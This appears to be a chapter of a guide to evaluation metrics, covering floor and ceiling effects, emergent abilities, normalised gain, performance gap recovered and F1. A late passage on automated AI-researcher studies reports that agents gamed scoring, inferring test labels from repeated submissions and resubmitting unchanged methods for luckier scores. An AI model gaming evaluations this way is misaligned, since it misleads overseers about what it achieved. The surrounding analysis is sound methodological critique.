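If a method raises a weak model's per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, exact match rises only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On 200 questions, the expected number of correct answers goes from about zero to about two, which is easy to dismiss as luck. If the method raises a strong model's per-token accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99, exact match rises by 70 points. The floor therefore produces the opposite error to the ceiling, because the method seems to help the strong model far more even though the weak model gained slightly more per token.

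The formula assumes that token errors are independent, but in practice they aren't. One early mistake can cause more errors in the rest of an answer, and a model that has learned a fact will often get every token of it right. If errors cluster in a few answers, more answers are entirely correct than the formula predicts. The formula still explains why exact-match scores on long answers can be close to zero, and why a finer metric may show progress that exact match misses.

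Exact match may still be the right metric for a user, because someone who needs a working program gains nothing from one that is 90% correct. Per-token accuracy is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a method is having any effect yet.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Floor effects are central to a dispute over whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the evidence. Under the standard definition, from Wei and colleagues (2022), an ability is emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and the small models' results would not have predicted it. In one well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

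Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that such jumps come from the metric. Suppose each sum has a four-digit answer and the model is equally likely to get each digit right. The three scores then correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. These accuracies rise steadily, especially since the largest model has 13 times as many parameters as the middle one.

According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer's team tested the idea on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they replaced accuracy with token edit distance, the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then kept accuracy but added test questions, so that they could distinguish very low scores from zero. The small models scored above chance, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. The team also produced apparent emergence in image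 models by choosing a suitable metric.

Berti and colleagues disagree, pointing out that if a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gets 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is one edit from the correct one but wrong by 7,000. Edit distance may therefore reward answers that share most of their digits with the correct one over answers that are numerically closer. They also object that the smooth accuracy curves use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look modest. This second objection is weaker, because Schaeffer's claim is about whether the rise is predictable, and a large rise can be predictable.

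Other results are harder to attribute to the metric. Wei and colleagues found sharp jumps even with partial credit on four tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for jumps on multiple-choice exams, where answer length is not an issue. They tested three models of different sizes at many points in training and compared their exam scores with their training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese exam, followed the same pattern.

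Du and colleagues then rescored both exams with two continuous metrics. The average probability that a model gave to the correct option also began to rise only near the threshold. The other metric, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It started to improve earlier, which might look like hidden progress. But a model that gives every option a probability of 25% scores

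(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

while one that always puts all its confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average. A model can therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning a single answer. Du and colleagues found that the score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

This is good evidence that the turning point is not an artifact of using accuracy as the metric. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because Du and colleagues describe the scores as climbing gradually after the threshold. They also found a threshold on two sets of mathematical word problems, but they scored those by exact match and tried continuous metrics only on the two exams, so Schaeffer's explanation could still apply to the word problems.

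Later work suggests that the way researchers summarise repeated training runs also affects whether a jump appears. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on synthetic tasks, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, the runs split into one group that failed and another that succeeded. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but the most common result changed abruptly.

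Suppose failed runs score 10% and successful ones 90%. If the share of successful runs rises from 40% to 60%, the average rises from 42% to 58%, but the median jumps from 10% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model of each size may see either a jump or a gradual rise, depending on luck. Zhao's team also partly retrained two existing language models with 80 seeds, and MMLU scores remained split under a continuous metric.

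In 2025, Sun and Wang examined public scores for thousands of models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. The same year, Gu and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies and found sharp transitions in how much the models memorised, even when they measured memorisation with a continuous loss. Sun and Wang's results do not rule out such jumps, because pooling thousands of models with different designs and training data can smooth out jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families.

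Some researchers think score curves cannot settle whether an ability is emergent. Krakauer and colleagues (2025) would call an ability emergent only if researchers could identify a simpler internal mechanism that explains it. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also argues that the debate over metrics misses what emergence is. Their definitions make the shape of the curve less important, but they don't help predict next year's scores. For that purpose, the evidence supports a limited version of Schaeffer's claim. All-or-nothing metrics can make steady progress look like a jump, but some turning points remain when the metric is continuous.

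### A trial in which few people succeeded

A randomised trial shows how a floor can leave even the direction of an effect uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use AI models. The primary endpoint (the main test, chosen in advance) was completing all of tasks 2, 3 and 4.

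Only nine people did so: 4 of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which suggests that AI made success less likely. But two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The finer measures mostly favour AI:

| Measure | Ratio of success rates, AI to no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Primary endpoint, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
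| Primary endpoint, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Task 2, completed | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Task 2, milestone | 1.17 | 0.95 to 1.46 |
| Task 3, milestone | 1.21 | 0.71 to 2.06 |
| Task 4, milestone | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.19 |
| Task 5, milestone | 1.97 | 0.87 to 4.55 |

The pooled model is a Bayesian regression that uses results from all five tasks to estimate each person's skill and the effect of AI. Evidence from the tasks that more people completed moves the estimate for the primary endpoint from below 1 to above 1, with no new data on that endpoint. The model gives a 78% probability that AI raised the chance of reaching the primary endpoint.

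Hong and colleagues also broke tasks 2 to 5 into smaller steps and compared how far people got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, but these comparisons are largely redundant because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A regression on the furthest step each person reached gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

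Every interval in the table includes 1, so the results establish neither a benefit on any of these measures nor a reversal on the primary endpoint. The only significant completion result came from the 128 people who attended nearly every session, whose ratio for task 2 was 1.28 (interval 1.02 to 1.63). Having AI might have affected attendance, so this comparison loses some of the protection of randomisation. Hong and colleagues registered the milestones in advance, but they added the pooled model after low success rates had weakened their planned tests.

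The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when success rates were this low. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its primary result therefore cannot show that AI has no effect. The finer measures make a modest benefit more likely than harm, but they mostly capture partial progress on a task rather than completion.

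### Estimating what a capped scale hides

Survey scales often have a ceiling. If the highest possible answer is 100, two people who both choose it may hold views of different strengths. The ceiling can therefore reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose group A has two people with views of strength 60 and 150, and group B has two with views of strength 90 and 100. Group A has the higher true average, 105 against 95. But the scale records the 150 as 100, so A's measured average is 80, below B's 95.

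Tobit regression tries to undo this. It assumes that each person has a hidden score

y* = a + b × treated + e,

where "treated" is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for the others, b is the effect of the treatment, and e is random variation that follows a bell curve. The survey records y* if it lies within the scale and the nearest limit if it doesn't. For an answer inside the scale, the model uses the probability density of that exact value. For an answer at the maximum, it uses the probability that y* is at or above the maximum. The estimate of b is the value that makes all the answers together most likely.

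For example, suppose a treatment raises the average hidden score from 90 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. If recorded scores are capped at 100, their averages are about 86 and 92, so the effect looks like 6 points. But the share of people at the maximum also rises from 31% to 50%, and Tobit regression uses this to recover the full 10 points.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the method to check a surprising difference between two experiments. In both, people wrote a story with an AI system about how a distant risk might affect their own lives. Compared with writing about something unrelated, this increased support for satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.10, which was not significant. People in the science experiment may have already supported science so strongly that the scale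 had no room to show an increase.

Many people gave the maximum answer to one of the two science questions, but the share was almost the same in both groups, at 27.6% of those who wrote about science funding and 27.4% of those who wrote about something unrelated. Tobit regression gave the same estimate as an ordinary comparison of averages, 0.02 standard deviations. On the other science question, hardly anyone gave the maximum answer, and Tobit regression changed the estimate only from 0.12 to 0.13.

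The ceiling had more effect in the satellite experiment, where Tobit regression raised the range of estimates for the seven questions from 0.48–0.62 to 0.53–0.72. Correcting for the ceiling therefore makes the difference between the experiments slightly larger. A modest effect on the science question with many answers at the maximum is still possible after the correction, because the 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.23. The two experiments also asked different questions on different scales, which the correction does not address.

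The correction also depends on assumptions about unobserved scores. Ashkinaze and colleagues assume that these scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. If a treatment makes opinions more varied without changing their average, more people will reach the maximum, and the model may estimate a shift in the average that didn't happen. The model also treats an answer of 4 on a five-point scale as an exact measurement, when it probably covers a range of views. An evaluator can compare the observed answers inside the scale with the assumed curve, but cannot check the curve's shape beyond the maximum.

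Tobit regression is unsuitable for a benchmark of right-or-wrong questions because a model that gets 98% of them right has no hidden accuracy above 100%. An evaluator also can't tell from its answers how the model would do on harder questions, and has to write harder ones to find out.

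## Improvement relative to the room left

A gain of 5 percentage points is half of what a system at 90% could still gain, but only a tenth of what a system at 50% could. Researchers therefore often divide a gain by something before comparing it with another, and the choice of divisor can decide which gain looks larger. Write b for the baseline's score and m for the method's, both as fractions of 1. There are four common measures:

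- The percentage-point gain is m − b, multiplied by 100.
- The relative gain is (m − b)/b, the gain as a share of the starting score.
- The relative error reduction is the share of the baseline's errors that the method removes. The error rate falls from 1 − b to 1 − m, so this share is (m − b)/(1 − b).
- The normalised gain is (m − b)/(M − b), where M is the best attainable score. The divisor, M − b, is the headroom.

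If the best attainable score is 100%, then M is 1, and error reduction and normalised gain are the same quantity.

| | From 50% to 60% | From 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point gain | 10 | 5 |
| Relative gain | 20% | 5.6% |
| Error reduction, or normalised gain | 20% | 50% |

Each measure is useful for a different purpose. The point gain is the number of additional right answers a user can expect per hundred questions. The relative gain matters to a firm that earns a fee for every invoice its software reads correctly, because its income would rise by 20% in the first case and 5.6% in the second. A firm that pays staff to fix misread invoices would care more about error reduction, since the first improvement saves a fifth of that work and the second saves half.

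Normalised gain also depends on the maximum achievable score. If mistakes in the answer key limit even a perfect system to 96%, the normalised gain from 90% to 95% is 83% instead of 50%. The normalised gain from 50% to 60% rises only from 20% to 22%.

Normalised gain works less well for losses than for gains. It cannot exceed 100%, but it can fall far below −100%, because a system near the maximum score has little room to improve and many points to lose. A drop from 99% to 90%, for example, counts as −900%.

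Dividing each student's gain by the room they had left to improve can reverse the sign of the average gain. Suppose one student improves from 20% to 60% on a test and another falls from 90% to 70%. Their average score rises from 55% to 65%, which is a normalised gain of 0.22. But their individual normalised gains are 0.5 and −2, which average −0.75. Whether the class appears to have improved therefore depends on whether the teacher averages before or after dividing.

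### The dispute over normalised gain in teaching

Normalised gain became popular in physics education after Richard Hake used it in 1998 to compare courses. Students took the same test of basic concepts before and after a course, and Hake divided the class's average gain by its headroom. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) summarises his case for the measure. In his data, final scores and raw gains correlated with students' initial knowledge, but normalised gain did not. It also separated teaching styles, with every lecture-based course scoring below 0.3 and most courses with active participation scoring between 0.3 and 0.7.

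Nissen and colleagues compared normalised gain with Cohen's d, which divides the average gain by the standard deviation of the scores. They used data from 4,551 students in 89 courses at 17 institutions, who took one of nine tests in physics, chemistry, biology or mathematics. About 42% of the students were missing a usable score from the start or the end of the course. The researchers filled these gaps by multiple imputation, which creates many plausible versions of the missing data and combines the results.

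Normalised gain and Cohen's d correlated at 0.75 across courses. Normalised gain tended to be higher in courses whose students started with higher scores (a correlation of 0.43), while Cohen's d was not significantly correlated with starting scores (−0.11). Nissen and colleagues concluded that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start ahead.

They then compared men and women in 43 courses. Men had higher average starting scores in 41 of them. Men learned more than women in 33 courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d (or 23, according to the paper's discussion section). About ten courses therefore favoured men by the first measure but not by the second.

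For example, suppose men in a class rise from 60% to 72% and women from 40% to 55%. Women gain more points, 15 against 12, but men have the higher normalised gain, 30% of the room left against 25%. If the standard deviation is 20 points in both groups, Cohen's d is 0.75 for women and 0.60 for men. Nissen and colleagues call a course equitable if it does not widen an existing gap between groups. This class narrows the gap from 20 points to 17, so it is equitable by their definition, which agrees with Cohen's d but not with normalised gain.

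The correlation with starting scores is weaker evidence of bias. Well-prepared students may really learn more, and Nissen and colleagues themselves point out that past achievement strongly predicts future achievement. If so, a fair measure of learning should correlate with starting scores, and Cohen's d may fail to show a real difference. A defender of normalised gain can also argue that the last few questions on a test are usually the hardest, so a point gained near the top represents more learning.

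Cohen's d also depends on who takes the course. A gain of 10 points gives a d of 1.0 in a class with a standard deviation of 10 points, but 0.5 in a class with a standard deviation of 20. Nissen and colleagues count this as an advantage near the ceiling, where scores bunch together and further gains are harder. But scores also bunch together when a college admits students of similar ability, which doesn't make it harder for them to learn.

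Earlier studies had also reached different conclusions about equity with different measures. Willoughby and Metz (2009) found that men did better than women on normalised gain, but not on other measures of gain, in course grades or on exams. By contrast, Lorenzo and colleagues (2006) used normalised gain and average scores to conclude that the most interactive physics courses had eliminated the gender gap by the end of term, but Rodriguez and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question with effect sizes and found that a gap remained.

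Researchers disagree even about the direction of the bias. Coletta and Phillips (2005) found, as Nissen's team later did, that classes with higher starting scores had higher normalised gains. Marx and Cummings (2007) found a bias towards low starting scores when researchers calculate the gain for each student and then average, because a few high-scoring students whose scores fall can pull the average down sharply. They proposed dividing a loss by the starting score instead of the headroom. In the two-student example, this changes the second student's result from −2 to −0.22 and the average from −0.75 to 0.14.

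Nissen and colleagues recommend replacing normalised gain with Cohen's d. For questions of equity, they also suggest modelling each student's final score while controlling for the starting score. This approach is better because it estimates the effect of starting scores from the data instead of building it into a formula.

### A control for low starting scores

Groups that start low may also improve more for reasons unrelated to the method. Strozzi (2026) tried to allow for this in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. A small language model had to work out text-editing programs from examples, then trained on its own correct solutions. Strozzi wanted to know whether this training helped most with the category of task on which the model was weakest. He calculated the share of headroom closed, another name for normalised gain, for each category. As a control, he chose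 a category that started about as low as the weak one.

The table gives the results of the first round of training on the easier of two sets of tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts is correct.

| Category | Tasks solved, before and after | Gain in points | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 and 16 of 56 | 8.9 | 11% |
| Easy | 81 and 85 of 135 | 3.0 | 7% |
| Low-scoring control | 10 and 13 of 67 | 4.5 | 5% |

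The weak category improved most on both measures. If its low starting score fully explained this, the control should have improved about as much, but it didn't. The order of the other two categories depends on the measure, since the control gained more points but the easy category gained a larger share of the points still available to it.

The evidence is thin, because the weak category gained only five tasks and the control three. The categories also overlap, since 29 of the 67 control tasks are in the weak category. In the second round, the order reversed on the harder set of tasks, where the control closed 9.8% of its headroom, the easy category 6.2% and the weak category 4.4%. Strozzi used a single random split of the examples for this analysis and describes the first-round pattern as temporary.

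He also reports that the gains from self-training shrink as the remaining headroom shrinks. Four training runs on the easier tasks started at about 46% and gained an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 points in the second. If gains were proportional to the distance from 100%, the second-round gain would have been about 6.2 points. Shrinking headroom can explain the slowdown only if the model's practical maximum is far below 100%.

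### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides a gain by the distance to another model's score instead of a fixed maximum. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced it at OpenAI to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In their experiments, a small model plays the part of the people:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels. Its score is the weak performance.
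2. The small model labels new examples, mistakes included, and a large model trains on those labels. This large model is the student.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure is then

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student beats its teacher.

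They found it in almost all of their experiments, though its size varied. With their smallest teacher and largest student, the median PGR on 22 language tasks was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions. When models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, PGR was usually only about 10%. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same formula.

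PGR is informative when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is wide, but it becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. Suppose the weak model scores 0.80 and the student 0.815. PGR then depends heavily on the ceiling:

| Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 0.79 | −1.5 |

The student's accuracy is the same in every row. In the last row, it beats both other models, but its PGR is negative because the ceiling is below the weak model. With that ceiling, lower accuracy gives a higher PGR, so a student that scored 0.785, worse than both other models, would have a PGR of +1.5.

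### How uncertain the ratio is

All three scores in the formula are estimates, so each contributes to the error in PGR. Write s, w and c for the scores of the student, the weak model and the ceiling, D for the gap c − w, and R for the PGR, (s − w)/D. If the scores are off by small amounts δs, δw and δc, the numerator is off by δs − δw and the gap by δc − δw. To a first approximation, R is then off by

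δR ≈ [(δs − δw) − R(δc − δw)] / D = [δs − (1 − R)δw − Rδc] / D.

If the three errors are independent, their variances add. The standard error of PGR is therefore about

SE(R) ≈ √(SE(s)² + (1 − R)² SE(w)² + R² SE(c)²) / |D|.

With 1,600 test questions, an accuracy near 0.80 has a standard error of 0.01. In the example with a ceiling of 0.82, R is 0.75 and D is 0.02, so the standard error of PGR is 0.01 × √1.625 / 0.02, or about 0.64. With a gap of 0.20 and the other figures unchanged, the standard error would be about 0.06. Getting the same precision with the 0.02 gap would take 100 times as many questions.

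Testing all three models on the same questions reduces error. If the questions happen to be easy and raise all three scores equally, the errors cancel exactly in the formula. Random differences between training runs don't cancel, so the researcher also needs to repeat the training.

The formula fails when the gap is not much larger than its standard error, which is 0.014 in the example. Fieller's method is safer. It tests, for each possible value of R, whether s − (1 − R)w − Rc differs significantly from zero. Here the test rejects no value at the 5% level, so the data are consistent with any PGR, positive or negative.

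The uncertainty in PGR is manageable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is wide. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The ceiling is 0.898, which implies a gap of about 0.21. Dividing 0.009 by 0.21 gives almost exactly 0.042, so the reported ±0.042 seems to leave out any uncertainty in the scores of the weak model and the ceiling. If those scores were as uncertain as the student's, the range would widen to about ±0.052.

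### PGR beside raw accuracy

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports both accuracy and PGR, so readers can see what PGR alone leaves out. Guo and Yang trained students on weak labels for four tasks and tested whether removing the labels on which the weak model had low confidence would help. The rows below come from several pairs of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and all accuracies are percentages.

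| Task | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Change in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 79.0 | 60.5 | 86.5 | −18.5 | −2.44 |
| School mathematics | 11.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | −2.4 | −2.43 |
| Exam questions | 40.4 | 44.8 | 60.9 | +4.4 | 0.22 |
| School mathematics | 5.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 | +0.4 | 0.24 |
| Common sense | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.1 | +0.6 | None (formula gives −2.0) |
| Ethics | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.5 | −22.5 | None (formula gives 7.8) |

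A loss of 18.5 points and one of 2.4 points have almost the same PGR. A gain of 4.4 points has a slightly lower PGR than a gain of 0.4. In the last two rows, the weak model beats the ceiling, and Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid. If PGR were counted in those rows, the student that lost 22.5 points would have the highest PGR in the table, and the student that beat both other models would have a negative one. The "ceiling" is the score of one trained model, so another model can exceed it, as that student did.

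Averaging PGR over tasks can reverse a comparison between methods. For one pair of models, Guo and Yang compared training the student on all the labels that passed their filter with training it on a smaller sample of those labels. Across the four tasks, the full set gave the higher mean accuracy (53.9% against 53.1%), but the smaller sample gave the higher mean PGR (0.32 against 0.29). The gap in school mathematics is only 1.6 points, so a lead of 0.3 points there adds as much to mean PGR as a lead of 2 points on the exam questions.

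Researchers at EleutherAI, an organisation that studies openly available models, also found narrow gaps when they calculated PGR on 25 datasets, using AUROC instead of accuracy. They left out four datasets on which the weak model, the student and the ceiling all had an AUROC above 0.999, and they cut some extremely low PGRs from one graph. When they tuned a set of simpler classifiers, they plotted the plain difference in AUROC from the weak labels, which avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by anything.

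EleutherAI also tested the confidence term that had worked so well for Burns and colleagues. It gave better results on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets. EleutherAI used two tests that account for the size of each difference, and they gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. A one-sided sign test, which uses only the number of wins and losses, gives stronger evidence, with a p-value of 0.013, so some of the five losses must have been large. The models were also much smaller than those for which Burns and colleagues had found the biggest benefit.

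Even a precise PGR may not show whether learning from the weak model is worthwhile. Suppose the weak model scores 0.60, the student 0.75 and the ceiling 0.80, which gives a PGR of 0.75. A developer who has 200 correct labels could train the strong model on those labels directly. If that model scores 0.78, learning from the weak model is a waste of effort, but if it scores 0.70, the weak labels are worth having, even though PGR is the same in both cases.

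A comparison with a strong model trained on the few correct labels available is therefore more useful to this developer. It is also more stable, because it is a simple difference between two accuracies. A fair comparison should include the correct labels used to train the weak model, since the strong model could have learned from those too. Burns and colleagues used PGR anyway because they were interested in a future in which nobody can supply correct labels for the hardest tasks. PGR estimates how much of a model's ability weak supervision can bring out, even though nobody could calculate PGR in that future.

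### Headline results in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic used PGR to measure how well AI systems can do research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Both models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

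The text gives these results as PGRs but doesn't give the accuracies of the weak model and the ceiling. The improvement from 0.23 to 0.97 is 74% of the gap, which would be 3.7 points if the gap were 5 points and 22 points if it were 30. Wen and colleagues say they chose the two models partly because the gap between them was substantial, so the result is unlikely to come from dividing by a tiny gap.

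A more serious concern is that the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one with the best score. Others changed one prediction at a time and worked out the correct labels from whether PGR rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to choose between methods. A score chosen this way is likely to be too high.

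Tests on new tasks give a better idea of what the agents achieved. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding result was about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The second method tested had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding.

The researchers also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reported an accuracy gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, while another method reached 0.97. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the best method would work on a larger model.

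*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also reports the share of headroom closed. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. The best methods closed 82% of the headroom for deception and 26% for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The gain in points depends on the starting score. Closing 82% of the headroom takes a model from 50% to 91%, a gain of 41 points, or from 90% to 98.2%, a gain of 8.2 points.

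Each of these figures combines three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of headroom closed on each, then take the geometric mean, which counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This favors balanced progress, so a method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 20%, while one that closes 30% on each scores 30%. With an ordinary average, the first method would score 60% and the second would still score 30%.

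For ratios to a reference machine's speed, the geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference. For the share of headroom closed, the ranking by geometric mean can depend on the baseline, because the formula subtracts the baseline before dividing. Suppose one method scores 0.60 on each of two benchmarks and another scores 0.90 and 0.45. With a baseline of 0.40 on both, the first method closes more of the headroom on average, 33% against 26%. With a baseline of zero, the second closes more, 64% against 60%. Starting from a weaker model can therefore reverse the ranking even if the final scores stay the same.

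Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. An idea that improved every benchmark but one could still score zero.

The agents also tried far more methods, about 150 per problem, and could learn from the results, while the researchers contributed one to seven ideas per problem and could not revise them. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 noisy scores would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average, compared with about 1.4 for the best of seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Some agents exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method,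 hoping for a luckier score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating found.

The evidence that the methods help is stronger than the evidence of how much they help. On a separate benchmark that the agents had never seen, the top-scoring method for each of the ten problems beat the untrained model.

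## Scores for one class and scores for the whole ranking

A method can change a classifier's labels without improving the order in which it ranks the cases, or improve the order without changing the labels. Whether the method appears to help can therefore depend on whether the metric scores the labels or the ranking.

### Moving the threshold

The example classifier from the first section catches 60 of 100 positives and raises 40 false alarms among 900 negatives. Lowering its threshold, but by less than in that section, increases these counts to 80 positives caught and 120 false alarms.

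| Metric | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives labelled correctly and the share of negatives labelled correctly. The lower threshold looks better on the first two metrics and worse on the other three. AUROC stays the same because the classifier still ranks the cases in the same order.

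A method can have this effect without anyone changing the threshold. For example, retraining a classifier on data with extra positives can raise every score, so that more cases pass a threshold fixed at 0.5. The method would then appear to help if measured by recall and to harm if measured by F1, although it has not made the classifier any better at telling positives from negatives. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) points out that two classifiers can have identical curves and still differ in accuracy and F1.

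The lower threshold catches 20 more positives but adds 80 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed positive is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. That is a reason to lower the threshold but not to adopt the method, because the baseline's owner could simply lower its threshold instead. A fair comparison sets both thresholds by the same rule, on data kept apart from the test set. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a guide to metrics for medical images, describes one such rule, which is to fix a target on one metric, such as a recall of 0.95, and compare the systems on another.

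### A better ranking with the same labels

Suppose that a baseline also catches 60 positives with 40 false alarms, but orders the cases at random on each side of the threshold. Of the 90,000 positive-negative pairs, it correctly orders the 51,600 that the confusion table guarantees and half of the 36,800 that the table does not determine. Its AUROC is 70,000 / 90,000, or 0.78.

A new method moves the 40 missed positives to just below the threshold, ahead of all 860 true negatives. That corrects the order of 17,200 pairs and raises AUROC to 0.97. Precision, recall, F1 and accuracy don't change, because no case crosses the threshold.

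Whether this is an improvement depends on how many cases the user can examine. A clinic that can examine only the 100 patients with the highest scores finds 60 positives with either system. If it can examine 140, it finds all 100 positives with the new method and about 62 with the baseline.

### The F1 of labelling everything positive

On F1, labelling every case negative scores zero, but labelling every case positive is a much stronger baseline. If the prevalence is π, its precision is π and its recall is 1, so

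F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π).

Labelling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.02 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore well above this trivial score at 10% prevalence but below it at 50%.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by labeling every case positive. If it labels a random share q of the cases positive, its precision is about π, the share of cases that are actually positive, and its recall is about q. Its F1 is then about 2πq / (π + q), which rises until q reaches 1.

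They also show that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold for F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. F1 equals twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of cases labeled positive plus the number that are actually positive. Labeling one more case positive adds 1 to the denominator and, if the case has probability p of being positive, adds 2p to the numerator on average. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1.

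So a classifier whose best F1 is 0.60 should use a threshold of 0.30. If a researcher tunes the new method's threshold but leaves the baseline's at the usual 0.5, the new method may get a higher F1 only because of the tuning.

Tuning the threshold on too few positives can also select a bad one. Suppose a classifier's scores are pure noise, and the researcher tunes on 5,000 cases of which 50 are positive. Labelling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.020. But there is about a 26% chance that the 100 top-scored cases include at least two positives, in which case labelling only those 100 positive gives an F1 of at least 0.027. The researcher would then pick the higher threshold, which would score about 0.013 on new data. Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and show that F1 is especially prone to it when positives are rare.

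### F1 for the other class

F1 ignores true negatives, so it changes if the researcher swaps which class is called positive. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) gives an example with 10,000 cases, all but 50 of them positive. The classifier labels 1,040 cases negative, and only 45 of those labels are right. Its F1 is 0.947 for the positive class but only 0.083 for the negative class. Even on the positive class, it scores lower than labelling every case positive, which would give an F1 of 0.997.

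Macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for each class. It can rank two systems differently from F1 for the positive class. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are positive and a classifier labels 65% of each class correctly.

| Metric | Label everything positive | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1, positive class | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| F1, negative class | 0 | 0.65 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
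| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.65 |

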